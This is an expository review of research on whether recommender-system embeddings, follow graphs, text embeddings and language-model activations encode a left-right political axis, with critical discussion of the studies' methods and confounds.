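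To find out which of the 12 components were political, the researchers needed a measure that could handle patterns confined to one end of the scale. For users at left-right position φ, they calculated

S_j(φ) = (average of component j at φ − average of component j overall) / σ_j

where σ_j is the component's standard deviation. If a component averages 0.02 across all users with a standard deviation of 0.05, and users on the far left average 0.12, then S is 2 for the far left. Averaging the absolute size of S over the whole left-right scale gives a single figure for the component.

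Of the 12 components, one picked out left-wing users with a score of 0.94, and another picked out right-wing users with a score of 0.59. No component scored above 0.16 for age or 0.14 for gender. A third component was related to attitudes towards elites, and the users who scored highest on it showed unusually little hostility towards them.

The averaged figure of 0.94 is compatible with the poster's best correlation of 0.27, although it looks much stronger. The averaged figure gives every stretch of the left-right scale the same weight, even where there are few users. A component that is high on the far left and close to zero everywhere else does well on that measure, but its correlation with the whole scale is modest because it doesn't separate centrists from conservatives.

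Websites provide a second check that doesn't depend on follows. An earlier project had grouped 440 French media outlets by which ones linked to one another. Outlets in its "Left Wing" category were 1.77 standard deviations above average on the left-wing component, while the next category, local news, was only 0.48 above. On the right-wing component, "Identitarian" outlets scored highest at 1.18, followed by "Right Wing" outlets at 0.81.

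The 2023 version of *How do recommendation algorithms learn and leverage political preferences of users?* (Faverjon) also lists the ten websites that score highest on each component. The left-wing list includes the investigative site Mediapart and the newspaper L'Humanité, and the right-wing list includes the weekly Valeurs actuelles and the French sites of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The petition site change.org is on the left-wing list too, but it publishes petitions of every kind, so its position presumably reflects the people who shared it.

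The left-right structure appears at the fitting step, when the program replaces the table's 426,014 columns with 12. The table already contains the political information, but it is spread over thousands of websites, none of which is a left-right scale by itself. After fitting, two of a user's 12 numbers contain much of that information. The recommender then multiplies those numbers by the websites' numbers, so the political information directly affects its predictions.

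According to the summary of Faverjon's (2023) *Relations between political preferences of users and recommendation algorithms on social medias*, profession and language were the main factors in the raw sharing data, while political opinion became a significant factor in the recommender's vectors. Faverjon suggests that this could help assess how far algorithms are responsible for polarization, but that would need more evidence. A factorization can't add political information that the sharing data lacked, and the ranking of factors may have changed only because the model dropped patterns that didn't help predict links. The finding also doesn't show whether users see more partisan content as a result.

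The experiment has an advantage over any study of a live platform because the researchers know exactly what went into the training, which included no party labels, survey answers or follow links. However, everyone in the panel followed several members of parliament, and such people share a lot of political links. A sample of all Twitter users would have given politics less weight, and might have produced components for celebrities or games before any for the left and right. Faverjon and colleagues see the selection as an advantage, because earlier research shows that left-right models describe the behaviour of such people well. The panel is therefore useful for studying how the structure forms, but poorly suited to estimating how strong it would be across a whole platform.

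### Reconstructing the embedding behind "Who to follow"

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied X's recommender itself. They recruited volunteers through French newspapers, radio and advertisements on Twitter, and offered them an analysis of their own feeds in return. Between January 2023 and May 2024, the 682 volunteers' browser plug-ins recorded about 2.5 million suggestions, covering more than 105,000 accounts. The researchers kept the 26,338 accounts that X had suggested to at least two volunteers, which together with the volunteers made a population of 26,509.

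X's vectors are secret, but Twitter had published the formula that turns them into scores. The researchers therefore looked for the vectors that would best explain what they had observed, if X was using that formula. They used two kinds of link, 110,164 suggestions and 4,441,670 follows among the accounts in the study, and combined them in one objective:

L = α L_suggestions + (1 − α) L_follows

Each half is the same calculation that Twitter used to train TwHIN, with real and fake links. The program made three fake links for every real one. Some used random accounts, some used popular ones, and others were deliberately difficult, using accounts that the volunteer's contacts followed but that X had not suggested.

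The weight α determines how much the suggestions count. At α = 0 the model learns only from follows, and at α = 1 only from suggestions. In both cases its AUC on data held back for choosing settings was below 0.65. AUC is the probability that the model gives a real link a higher score than a fake one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best mixture, with α at 0.626, reached 0.756.

The final test used a tenth of the suggestions, held out from training. The model scored an AUC of 0.700 at distinguishing them from accounts that were two steps away in the follow graph and that X had not suggested. Simple rules, such as choosing the accounts with the most followers, scored between 0.42 and 0.47. In another test, the model ranked real suggestions together with 100 accounts that X had not suggested, and the top-ranked account was a real suggestion 72.5% of the time.

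The table lists the best correlation the researchers found for each trait, adding attitudes towards elites and the basis of the users' scores.

| Trait | Basis of the users' scores | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right position | Which members of parliament they follow | 0.887 |
| Hostility to elites | Which members of parliament they follow | 0.863 |
| Interest in news | Share of their last 200 posts about news | 0.848 |
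| Popularity | Rank by number of followers | 0.730 |
| Age | A program's estimate from profile text and photo | 0.562 |
| Gender | A program's estimate from profile text and photo | 0.384 |

Left-right position ranks first in the table, which is striking because the system was not designed to learn it. But some traits are easier to measure than others, so the table is not a fair ranking of what the embedding stores. Errors in the age and gender estimates lower the correlations in the last two rows.

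### The robustness checks

The volunteers weren't typical users, since they tended to be left-leaning men over 35, and the plug-in couldn't record what they saw in the phone app. To test whether such problems mattered, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti changed the data or the settings, trained a new embedding, and measured how much of its variation matched the original after the best linear alignment. Repeat runs on unchanged data reached 85%, so each result should be compared with that figure.

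| Change | Variation shared with the original |
|---|---|
| None, new training run | 85% |
| Weight on suggestions lowered to 42.6% | 84% |
| Weight on suggestions raised to 87.6% | 78% |
| Invented suggestions added (19.6%) | 84% |
| Invented suggestions added (39.2%) | 82% |
| 36.9% of follow links removed | 80% |
| Only suggestions before May 2023 | 78% |
| Only suggestions after May 2023 | 77% |
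| Only suggestions to 284 male volunteers | 65% |
| Only suggestions to 218 left-leaning volunteers | 61% |
| Only suggestions to 186 volunteers over 35 | 55% |

The invented suggestions stand in for those that volunteers saw on their phones. X showed the average account to the same volunteer about five times, so the researchers reasoned that most suggestions on the phone would repeat ones the plug-in had already recorded. The plug-in would miss up to 19.6% of the accounts if volunteers spent half their time on other devices, and up to 39.2% if they spent three quarters. Adding that many random links hardly changed the result. The researchers also removed follow links to match the largest share of volunteers' follows that could have been out of date.

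The choice of volunteers matters much more. An embedding built from suggestions to people over 35 shares little more than half its variation with the original. Some of the drop must come from having less data, since the age, gender and political subgroups contain 186 to 284 people instead of 682. Comparing them with random groups of the same size would show how much of the drop is due to age, gender or politics.

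These checks test the embedding as a whole, and none recalculates the left-right correlation. Two embeddings could share 80% of their variation and still differ in how accurately they order users from left to right. Reporting the correlation for each variant would have been more useful, because it would show how stable the 0.887 is.

### What the correlation of 0.887 measures

Overfitting explains very little of the 0.887, as shuffling the labels showed. The harder question is whose embedding the researchers analysed.

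The training data has 40 follows for every suggestion. At the chosen setting, each suggestion counts 1.67 times as much as each follow, so follows have about 24 times the total weight. The suggestions supply about four links per suggested account, which is little information for estimating 256 numbers. Even in the variant with α at 0.876, follows outweigh suggestions by nearly six to one. The reconstruction is therefore mostly a new follow-graph embedding, built to Twitter's published design and adjusted to fit what X suggested.

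Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that the follow graph largely determines the result, and that X also learns from likes and shares. They argue that if some of the signals are enough for the system to learn users' ideology, the system as a whole can learn it, "at least locally". This is a reasonable argument about capability. Twitter did train vectors on follows with this formula, so its vectors very probably had a left-right direction too. The direction's strength on Twitter could have been higher or lower than 0.887, because a platform that trains on a billion nodes and many kinds of link has much more to fit into the same 256 numbers.

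Their other reply concerns the steps that X applies after ranking, such as diversification and moderation, which no outsider can reconstruct. They argue that if political traces survive in the observed suggestions despite those steps, the whole system must be able to learn politics. But the traces could also come from a part of the system that uses no embedding. Of the suggestions in their data, 62.4% were accounts two steps away in the follow graph, and at least eight of the volunteer's own contacts already followed half of those. A left-wing user mostly follows left-wing accounts, which mostly follow other left-wing accounts. A simple rule that suggests friends of friends would reproduce that pattern without learning anything.

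The cleanest way to separate these explanations is to train on suggestions alone and look for the left-right direction there. The article reports that this version predicts poorly, and it bases its left-right results on the mixture. A strong correlation in the suggestions-only version would be good evidence that X's own output contains the ordering, but a weak one would be hard to interpret because, with so few suggestions per account, it could simply reflect a shortage of data.

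Another problem is that the left-right scores also come from follows, so they can share the embedding's errors. For example, a left-wing journalist who covers the far right might follow mostly far-right politicians. The follow-based score and an embedding trained on the journalist's follows would both place the journalist on the right, and their agreement would count as a success even though both are wrong. The scores and the embedding may even use some of the same links, since the accounts in the study probably include many of the members of parliament whose followers determine the scores.

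One of the researchers' checks has the same weakness. They found that followers of the left-wing party La France Insoumise were to the left of followers of Emmanuel Macron's party, who were to the left of followers of the far-right Rassemblement National. A direction fitted to scores based on following those politicians should produce this order.

In Barberá's American data, follow-based positions correlated at 0.80 with positions estimated from campaign donations. If the French scores match users' real views about equally well, and the embedding contains no information about those views beyond what is in the scores, then its correlation with real views would be roughly 0.80 × 0.887, or 0.71. That is lower than its 0.887 correlation with the scores, but it is still strong and would still raise the study's privacy questions.

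The relationship probably doesn't depend entirely on the shared source. Interest in news, which researchers measured from what people post rather than whom they follow, has a correlation of 0.848 with its best direction, so this embedding can capture traits measured in a different way. The follow-based scores also have some support from the political stances that users express in their profiles. In Faverjon's poster, the recommender learned from the links users shared, while the left-right scores came from follows. Its correlation of 0.62 is lower than 0.887, but the users, period and type of model also differ, so we can't assume that the shared source explains the whole gap.

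Volunteers' own descriptions of their politics would provide a better test still. When they installed the plug-in, they could place themselves on an 11-point scale from left to right, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used these answers only to check their estimates of users' characteristics. Comparing the answers with the volunteers' positions on the embedding's axis would mean that one of the two measures didn't depend on whom people follow. The direction already exists, so this comparison would need no new fitting, and even a few hundred volunteers would give a meaningful result.

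Finally, the study's accounts are less typical than its description of them as regular users suggests. They are mainly accounts that X recommended. Half had more than about 8,000 followers, and 30% had the blue tick that Twitter then gave to public figures, journalists and influential organisations. The 8,249 with a left-right score also followed at least three members of parliament. The politics of such users are probably easier to infer from their follows than the politics of somebody who joined X to follow a football club.

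### X's recommender since January 2026

The suggestions that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected date from 2023 and 2024. Their article came out in February 2026, a few weeks after X published the code of a rebuilt recommender, so the finding describes an older system than the one that was current at publication.

TwHIN stored a vector for each user and updated it as the network changed. A follow from ten years ago still affected that vector as long as the link existed. Phoenix, the rebuilt system, bases a user's vector mainly on recent likes, replies and shares, so two users with the same engagement history should get similar vectors even if they follow different accounts. A user who loses interest in politics could move towards the middle of any partisan axis within weeks without unfollowing anybody.

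The reasons to expect a left-right direction still apply to the retrieval stage, which still uses inner products. If left-wing and right-wing users like different posts, separating them helps a model predict likes, and the experiment on shared links shows that a recommender can do this without follows. Engagement is a less clear signal than a follow, though. Someone who argues with opponents every day has a history full of the other side's posts, so a good model has to learn that an angry reply and a like have opposite political meanings.

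The ranking stage is different because its predictions are not a single inner product between a user vector and a post vector. It could contain political information in a form that no linear direction captures. The method that produced 0.887 might miss some of that information, so failing to find an axis in this stage would be weak evidence that politics plays no role there.

It is also unclear how much the rebuild affects "Who to follow". The published code is for the "For You" feed, which recommends posts, whereas the French study examined account suggestions. X could still be using vectors like TwHIN's for those suggestions, or it could have replaced them. To find out whether the left-right direction still exists, researchers would have to collect new suggestions and posts from volunteers and rebuild the vectors with a formula that fits the new model. For the feed, this would be harder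 than before because the volunteers' histories of likes and replies are now part of the input, so researchers would need to record what people do as well as what X shows them.

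## What besides ideology could the axis be measuring?

An axis can separate left-wing from right-wing politicians almost perfectly and still measure something other than ideology. The two groups and their followers differ in many ways, and any of those differences could produce the separation. Popularity can produce it when one party's politicians are more famous. A second political dimension, hostile following, people's jobs and the mix of users on a platform can also produce it. Each leaves different traces in the data, so researchers can test for it.

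### A second political dimension

If two kinds of disagreement both influence whom people follow, a single axis can blend them. Suppose the strongest axis in a follow graph equals 0.8 times a person's left-right position plus 0.6 times their hostility to elites. A firm conservative (+1) who trusts institutions (−1) scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A moderate left-winger (−0.5) who is hostile to elites (+1) scores −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2. Anyone who reads the axis as left-right would wrongly conclude that these two people have the same left-right position.

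For France, Peralta and colleagues used four dimensions to place 813 members of parliament and 230,254 Twitter users who followed at least three of them. The political scientists in the Chapel Hill survey had rated the French parties on 51 scales, and four dimensions described those ratings almost completely. Peralta and colleagues chose four scales (left-right position, nationalism, attitude to the European Union and hostility to elites) and converted the follow-based positions to them.

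They also grouped the politicians by which other politicians they followed. Two groups were on the right. The "liberal right" came mostly from the Republicans and the Centrists, while the "nationalists" included every member of Marine Le Pen's National Rally and some Republicans. The two groups overlap on the left-right scale but differ on nationalism and hostility to elites, so a left-right score alone would not show which group many of their members belong to.

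The four dimensions came from the survey, so the study doesn't show that the follow graph alone would have revealed them. Still, Faverjon and colleagues describe left-right position and attitude to elites as the two political dimensions that most determine whom French users follow.

The case for a single axis is stronger in the United States. Researchers ran correspondence analysis on 550 members of Congress and 1,821,272 of their Twitter followers in October 2020, kept the first three axes, and interpreted them using the words in people's profiles. The first axis separated 7,895 users who mentioned "republican" from 14,481 who mentioned "democrat" with an F1 score of 0.815. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most members of a group and seldom includes outsiders.) The best direction in the three-dimensional space did no better. Users' average position in each state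 also tracked the Republican share of the 2020 vote, with an R² of 0.756.

The researchers repeated the procedure for more than a dozen issues, and the directions that separated users well fell into five groups. Gun control and religion lined up with party. The other four groups were local versus global outlooks, welfare versus libertarianism, trust in science and experts, and a mixture of feminism, sexual diversity and mask-wearing. The evidence for these four groups is weaker because it depends on a few keywords. For example, someone who writes "local" in a profile may be a local reporter with no strong views on globalisation.

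The second axis may mostly distinguish organisations from private individuals. One end was full of accounts that described themselves as associations or official accounts, and the axis had almost no relationship with how states voted (R² = 0.002).

Researchers can test whether a left-right axis includes a second dimension by comparing accounts that have similar left-right positions but differ on that dimension, such as the French liberal right and the nationalists. If these two groups are nearly as far apart on the axis as left and right are, the axis measures more than left-right position.

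### Followers who disapprove

Follow-based models treat every follow as a sign of political closeness, but people also follow politicians they dislike. Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, found that about 10% of the politicians, pundits and news organisations that partisan Americans followed belonged to the other side. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers inferred each user's side from the accounts they followed, which can misclassify people who follow many opponents.

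How people share their opponents' posts gives some idea of why they follow those opponents. When liberals shared a post from a conservative account, they added a comment 37% of the time, compared with 8% for posts from their own side. Conservatives added one to 33% of the liberal posts they shared and 6% of those from their own side. About two-thirds of the comments on opponents' posts were negative. But more than three-quarters of the opponents' posts that users shared had no negative comment added, so it would be wrong to assume that all cross-party following is hostile.

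Even a minority of hostile followers can change an account's estimated position a lot. If a politician has 800 supporters at −1 and 200 critics at +1, the average follower is at −0.6, so the politician looks more moderate than a colleague with the same supporters and no critics. If the critics' follows could count as negative, the average would be (−800 − 200)/1,000, or −1.

Follow graphs contain no negative links, but the votes on Menéame do. On this Spanish site, people post links to news stories and vote stories and comments up or down. Everyone sees the same main page, so personalised recommendations can't have produced the divisions between users. For *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization*, Candellone, Babul and colleagues (2025) collected 1.9 million votes on stories and 3.1 million on comments, cast between December 2022 and August 2023. They placed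 users and news outlets with correspondence analysis, using only the upvotes, and again with a method called SHEEP, which uses both kinds of vote. SHEEP looks for the positions π that minimise

Σ A_ij (π_i − π_j)²

on a fixed overall scale, where A_ij is the number of upvotes between i and j minus the number of downvotes. If A_ij is positive, moving the two closer together lowers the sum. If it is negative, moving them apart does.

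The table shows how the two methods' placements of news outlets correlated with each other and with a left-right measure based on which outlets Spanish parties mentioned on Twitter.

| Correlation | Stories on the Ukraine war | Stories on Spanish politics |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two methods | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Upvotes only, with left-right measure | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Upvotes and downvotes, with left-right measure | 0.38 | 0.87 |

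On the war, neither method produced much of a left-right scale, because some left-leaning outlets strongly opposed Russia. Upvotes alone placed independent left-wing outlets such as Público and CTXT at about the same position as outlets funded by the Russian state. Adding downvotes moved the Russian outlet RT to the extreme, away from the ordinary left. Similarly, users who upvoted RT's stories looked like other left-wing critics of NATO until downvotes were added.

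Downvotes make up only 3% of votes on Menéame, so Candellone and colleagues checked whether the difference between SHEEP's result and that of correspondence analysis came from the choice of algorithm. They gave SHEEP the real upvotes and added an artificial negative link wherever two users had no link. The result closely resembled that of correspondence analysis, so the real downvotes must account for the difference.

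The users SHEEP places furthest out cast many downvotes, so its extremes partly measure how combative people are. Upvotes alone gave a more regular scale for ordering users from left to right. The site's audience also leans left, and the hostile groups might look different on other sites.

In a follow graph, critics who follow an account from the other side can only pull it towards the centre, so a position far from the centre is better evidence of ideology than one near it. But the axis may still group an extreme account with its milder neighbours, as the upvotes did with RT and Público.

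Bluesky, a platform similar to X, could provide a direct test because it makes public who blocks whom. Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, counted 287,539 users who blocked 758,681 accounts over 56 days in early 2024. Researchers could place politicians on the axis using follows alone, then add the blocks as negative links and see which politicians' positions change. They would have to exclude blocks of spam accounts, which aren't political.

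### Following as part of the job

Journalists often follow politicians because they have to write about them. *Exploring the Ideological Nature of Journalists' Social Networks on Twitter* (Wihbey, Dias Coleman and colleagues, 2017) compares the politics of the accounts that journalists follow with the politics of what they write, using data on 1,047 journalists at 25 American outlets and the 502,340 articles they wrote.

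The researchers scored the journalists' follows by putting the journalists in one table with 12,001 politically active users who were registered Democrats or Republicans. They compressed the table to five dimensions and used the members of Congress in it to find the combination of dimensions that best matched the members' DW-NOMINATE scores. The journalists' average scores by outlet correlated at 0.92 with a measure of the outlets' Facebook audiences.

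The article scores are based on how often each journalist used two sets of phrases, 57 typical of each party, chosen from 150,000 public statements by members of Congress. Only 648 of the journalists had written enough to be scored this way.

The two scores were only weakly related. Among journalists at the same outlet, those who followed mostly conservative accounts wrote articles about a quarter of a standard deviation more conservative than those who followed mostly liberal ones. The two groups were two standard deviations apart in whom they followed, so beyond what the outlet explains, follows account for less than 2% of the variation in the slant of journalists' articles.

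The accounts reporters follow are a weak guide to their politics. Jeremy Peters of the New York Times and James Hohmann of the Washington Post, two of the misplaced reporters, were among the journalists who followed the most right-leaning accounts. Peters frequently covered Republicans and Hohmann wrote analysis of the Trump administration, so their follows reflect their assignments more than their opinions.

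David Sanger of the New York Times had the opposite result, with some of the most left-leaning follows and some of the most right-leaning articles. Sanger covers national security, and the phrases most typical of Republicans in Congress included "nuclear deal with Iran" and "state sponsor of terrorism". The error is probably in the text score, which doesn't separate a reporter's subject from his opinions. A better text measure might show a closer link between whom journalists follow and what they write.

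A change of government would test whether people's work influences their position on the axis. If White House reporters move right on the axis when a Republican becomes president and left again when a Democrat does, the axis is tracking what they cover.

### Users who follow no politicians

Most users follow no political or news accounts from which a follow-based method could estimate their ideology. Wojcieszak and colleagues checked a random sample of 1,437,774 American Twitter users against a list of 2,624 politicians, pundits and news organisations, including Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Fox News and MSNBC. They found that 59.6% of the users followed none of these accounts, and only 23% followed three or more. By comparison, 70.7% followed at least one of 1,000 popular celebrities.

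The researchers could estimate a political position for only 180,203 users, or 13% of the sample. These users matter a great deal for political discussion, since they accounted for 86% of the sample's shares of posts from the listed accounts, but they are much less representative of the public. Of the users with a score, 64% counted as liberal, 20% as conservative and 16% as moderate, but we can infer little from this about the politics of the other 87%.

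A recommender's embedding makes it easy to mistake other traits for ideology. It has a vector for nearly every user, so a researcher can project even football fans who follow no politicians onto the partisan axis and get a score for each of them. Those scores may reflect only where the fans live or how old they are.

To check how much the axis depends on political enthusiasts, researchers can group users by how many political accounts they follow, fit an axis to each group, and compare the positions of the same politicians. If the politicians' order differs a lot between light and heavy followers of politics, the original axis describes a division among enthusiasts. For users who follow no political accounts, researchers need other evidence, such as a survey or voter registration.

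### A lopsided platform

The centre of the axis also depends on who uses the platform. Barberá's convention sets the average position of the users in the table to 0, so on a platform where most people are left-wing, 0 is a left-wing position.

Nogara and colleagues studied Bluesky users who had shared at least five links to websites rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, and averaged the ratings of the sites each user shared. They classed 74.61% of these users as left-leaning, 18.17% as centrist and 7.21% as right-leaning. Suppose that, on a scale fixed by outside evidence, the three groups are at −1, 0 and +1. Their average is then −0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.60. Rescaling to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gives:

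| Group | Share of users | Position on the outside scale | Position after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 74.61% | −1 | −0.54 |
| Centrist | 18.17% | 0 | +1.12 |
| Right-leaning | 7.21% | +1 | +2.77 |

Centrists are now further from zero than left-wingers are. A news agency followed only by centrists would appear clearly right-leaning, even though its articles and readers had not changed.

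The 74.61% figure probably overstates how left-wing these users are. Nogara and colleagues counted any average below zero as left-leaning, a cut-off they acknowledge is arbitrary. A user who shared nine links to sites rated "least biased" and one to a "left-center" site would average −0.1 and count as left-leaning. The data also comes from January to March 2024, before many more people joined.

Later data suggest the same thing, though. *Politics and Polarization on Bluesky* (Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues, 2025) uses data on the platform's activity from December 2024 to May 2025. On the most polarised topics, the smaller side made up only 1–2% of the users.

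Such an imbalance can hide the axis as well as shift its centre. If two camps are at −1 and +1 and the smaller contains a share p of the users, the variance between them is 4p(1 − p). This is 1 when the camps are equal, but 0.08 when p is 2%. Some other pattern might then explain the most variance, and on Bluesky that could well be language. When Nogara and colleagues grouped users by whose posts they reshared, the largest community mostly posted art and cartoons in Japanese. Of the two political communities among the top five, one was English-speaking and the other German-speaking.

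Republican anchor accounts are also scarce on Bluesky. *Who Leads in the Shadows?* (2025), a study of congressional Democrats on the platform, notes that Republican accounts were difficult to verify. An axis made by subtracting the Democrats' average vector from the Republicans' would then depend on a handful of Republicans, whose choice to join Bluesky may itself make them atypical of their party.

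Researchers can test for both problems by reweighting the users. On Bluesky, counting each right-leaning user about ten times would balance the two sides. If the accounts stay in the same order and only the zero point moves, the original axis was sound and needs only a new centre, which researchers can set using outlets with known audiences. If the order changes, the axis depended on the mix of users.

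### Other years, countries and platforms

An axis that works in one year can fail in another because people join and leave the platform. Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, compared the news sites that attracted likes, shares and comments on each platform around the American elections of 2020 and 2024. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix of sites, the similarity between the two years was 0.80 for YouTube, 0.72 for Reddit, 0.66 for Facebook and 0.48 for Twitter. Twitter in 2020 was more similar to Bluesky in 2024, at 0.61, than to Twitter in 2024.

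Individual users changed much less. Among 6,786 people active on Twitter in both 2020 and 2024, 96% of those who started on the left and 87% of those who started on the right stayed on the same side. The researchers conclude that users had mostly sorted themselves between platforms. If so, a user who stayed on Twitter and never changed their views would end up further left relative to the new average, and comparing two separately rescaled axes would wrongly show that user moving left.

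However, part of Twitter's low similarity may come from differences in the data. The 2020 collection contains 69.6 million links to rated news sites, compared with 1.45 million in the 2024 collection, and different research teams gathered the two collections in different ways.

New users can also arrive in sudden waves. According to *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025), nearly half a million accounts appeared on the platform shortly after Brazil banned X in 2024, and the great majority used Portuguese. An axis fitted to American politicians a month earlier would be of little use for measuring these users' politics.

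The main political division may differ between countries. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) compares five political dimensions by how closely each aligns with party. Economic left-right came first in only 17 of 139 countries, compared with 46 for anti-elite sentiment and 43 for social liberalism. In the Middle East and North Africa, the role of religion in government most often came first. These figures don't come from follow graphs, but they make it risky to assume that the strongest axis in a new country's follow graph is left-right.

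A partisan direction learned on some platforms can also work poorly on another. Ameen and Healey (2026), in *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses*, built one from the text of posts on Bluesky and on Truth Social, where most users are on the right. When they applied it to posts from X, the scores correlated at only 0.193 with ratings of the outlets the posts cited. This leaves little reason to trust the direction for placing a single post, though a low correlation is not surprising because individual posts are a noisy guide to an outlet's rating.

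The safest approach is to fit a new axis for each year, country and platform, then compare the accounts that appear in more than one. If politicians keep their order but ordinary users shift together, the centre has probably moved. If the politicians change order, the axes may be measuring different things. Following a fixed group of users over time, as Di Martino and colleagues did, helps separate changes in opinion from changes in the user population.

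### Getting new data

Fitting a new axis for X has become much harder. Twitter changed the terms of its data interface in the second quarter of 2023, and many research teams can no longer afford a new follow-graph study. Facebook's data tool CrowdTangle, which Di Martino and colleagues used for 2020, closed in August 2024, though Meta offers a replacement.

Without recent follow data, many researchers have to reuse old positions, which grow less accurate as audiences change, or recruit volunteers, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did. Volunteers can record what X shows them, but a few hundred people can't replace data on millions of users. These researchers also can't rerun the most useful checks, such as refitting the axis with different politicians or different kinds of user.

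Bluesky, by contrast, lets anyone record follows, likes, reposts and blocks for free as they happen. Salloum and colleagues collected this data with more than 98% uptime. Bluesky is the platform researchers can observe most completely, but it has few right-wing users and few verifiable Republican politicians, so it is a poor substitute for X for finding a left-right axis.

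## Does the same axis appear in embeddings learned from text, reposts and ratings?

Follow data from X is now hard to get, so researchers have good reason to look for a left-right axis in text, reposts and users' ratings of one another's contributions. They usually find one. However, many of these methods are trained on party labels or ratings of news outlets, whereas correspondence analysis needs outside information only to decide which end is left. Two axes may therefore agree just because they were derived from the same labels.

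### Words

A word embedding gives each word a vector that depends on which words tend to appear near it. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues published a test for gender bias in such embeddings. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", subtracted each pair's midpoint from both words' vectors, and found the direction the differences share. A supposedly neutral word counts as biased if its vector lines up with that direction.

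In *Studying Political Bias via Word Embeddings*, Gordon, Babaeianjelodar and Matthews (2020) applied this test to party, using more than a million tweets from 576 accounts of American presidential candidates and members of Congress. English has no obvious political counterparts of "she" and "he", so they looked at each party's most frequent words and wrote 28 pairs by hand, including "illegal" and "refugee". They kept the 20 pairs made up of single words found in the data.

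Such pairs are easy to get wrong. The list labels "trumpcare" Republican and "obamacare" Democratic, presumably because of whose policy each word names, but Democrats were the ones who tweeted about "Trumpcare". This doesn't affect the test, which ignores the order of the words within a pair. If a researcher instead averaged the differences between the words in each pair, this pair would partly cancel the others.

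Gordon and colleagues trained a separate embedding for each group of politicians and measured how strongly its words lined up with the political direction. The Republican presidential candidates scored highest, at 0.97, which they attribute to Donald Trump. But they had only 3,821 tweets from that group, compared with 363,772 from House Republicans, and vectors learned from so little text are unreliable. Otherwise they judged the embeddings by whether the results looked plausible. For example, the words closest to "immigrant" included "aliens" and "murder" in the Republican embedding and "refugees" and "undocumented" in the Democratic one.

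*Detecting Political Biases of Named Entities and Hashtags on Twitter* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) builds the political direction into the embedding. Its model, PEM, reserves one number in each word's vector for politics and uses the rest for meaning. PEM learns to predict neighbouring words, as an ordinary word embedding does, and to match each tweet to its author's party using a weighted average of the political numbers of the tweet's nouns and hashtags. A second program is trained to predict the party from the meaning numbers alone, while the word vectors are adjusted to make it fail. This pushes political information into the reserved number.

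PEM classified 99% of politicians' accounts correctly, but the researchers had split the tweets at random, so the model had been trained on other tweets by the same politicians. Among 2,975 ordinary users who stated their party, PEM classified 86% correctly, compared with 72% for BERT, an early transformer language model trained on the same tweets. For single tweets by these users, PEM's accuracy was 65%.

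Its most conservative hashtags included #va10, #ia03 and #wa04, which stand for congressional districts. Republicans happened to use them more, for instance to publicise a party forum in Virginia. A word's political score therefore reflects who uses it, much as an outlet's audience slant reflects who follows it. Xiao and colleagues also note that their text scores separated news outlets less clearly than earlier studies based on follows and retweets did.

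In *PRISM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to make text embeddings easier to interpret by building vectors in which every number belongs to a named topic, such as "Medicaid Overhaul and Health Care Funding". Their program groups similar news articles and keeps the groups that contain articles from both left-wing and right-wing outlets. A language model then names each topic and describes the typical left-wing and right-wing positions on it. Another model scores how well each article fits each description, and the article's value for the topic is the right-wing score minus the left-wing score. Topics the article doesn't cover get zero.

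A classifier using these vectors identified the political leaning of articles in one collection with 86.1% accuracy, while five other embeddings reached at most 51.3%. On a second collection it reached 73.5%, behind a model that had trained on that collection and scored 85.7%. Both collections label each article with its outlet's AllSides rating, so a conservative newspaper's report on roadworks counts as conservative. The second collection comes from only 13 outlets, so a classifier could score well by recognising each outlet's house style. Sun and colleagues warn that their topics may not separate an article's subject from its position.

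*POLAR* (Bento, Buzelin and colleagues, 2026) uses word lists to score individual users. It learns a vector for each user from their posts, then compares it with two lists of phrases, such as one about gun safety and one about gun rights. The score is the difference between the user's average similarity to each list, divided by the spread of all the similarities. To test whether a score could be due to chance, the method shuffles the phrases between the lists 2,000 times. The scores separated automated accounts from human ones and showed users of an extremist forum drifting to the right as they kept posting. Neither result involves party membership or votes, so it's unclear how well the scores would rank ordinary voters.

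### Directions inside large language models

Large language models also have a left-right direction, though their developers didn't set out to create one. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three open models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of Congress. They then fitted regressions to predict the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores from the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They combined predictions from the 32 most accurate attention heads, the parts of a model that bring together information from different words. For politicians left out of the fitting, the predictions had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.89 with the real scores, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores.

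As with follow-based placements, much of this is just the gap between the parties. If a method separates two equally large parties perfectly and has a rank correlation of ρ inside each, the total is

0.75 + 0.25ρ

so a total of 0.87 implies a ρ of about 0.48. This is a little below the within-party correlations of 0.55 and 0.61 that Barberá found using follows.

Kim and colleagues then applied the same regressions, fitted only on politicians, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with Ad Fontes Media's ratings. These correlations are good evidence that the direction covers politics in general. They are weaker evidence about the outlets themselves, because the models were trained on web text that describes the outlets' reputations and may include the ratings.

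Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to look for a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A fitted direction did so with an AUC of 0.945. The direction found by subtracting the average Democratic vector from the average Republican one had an AUC of only 0.715.

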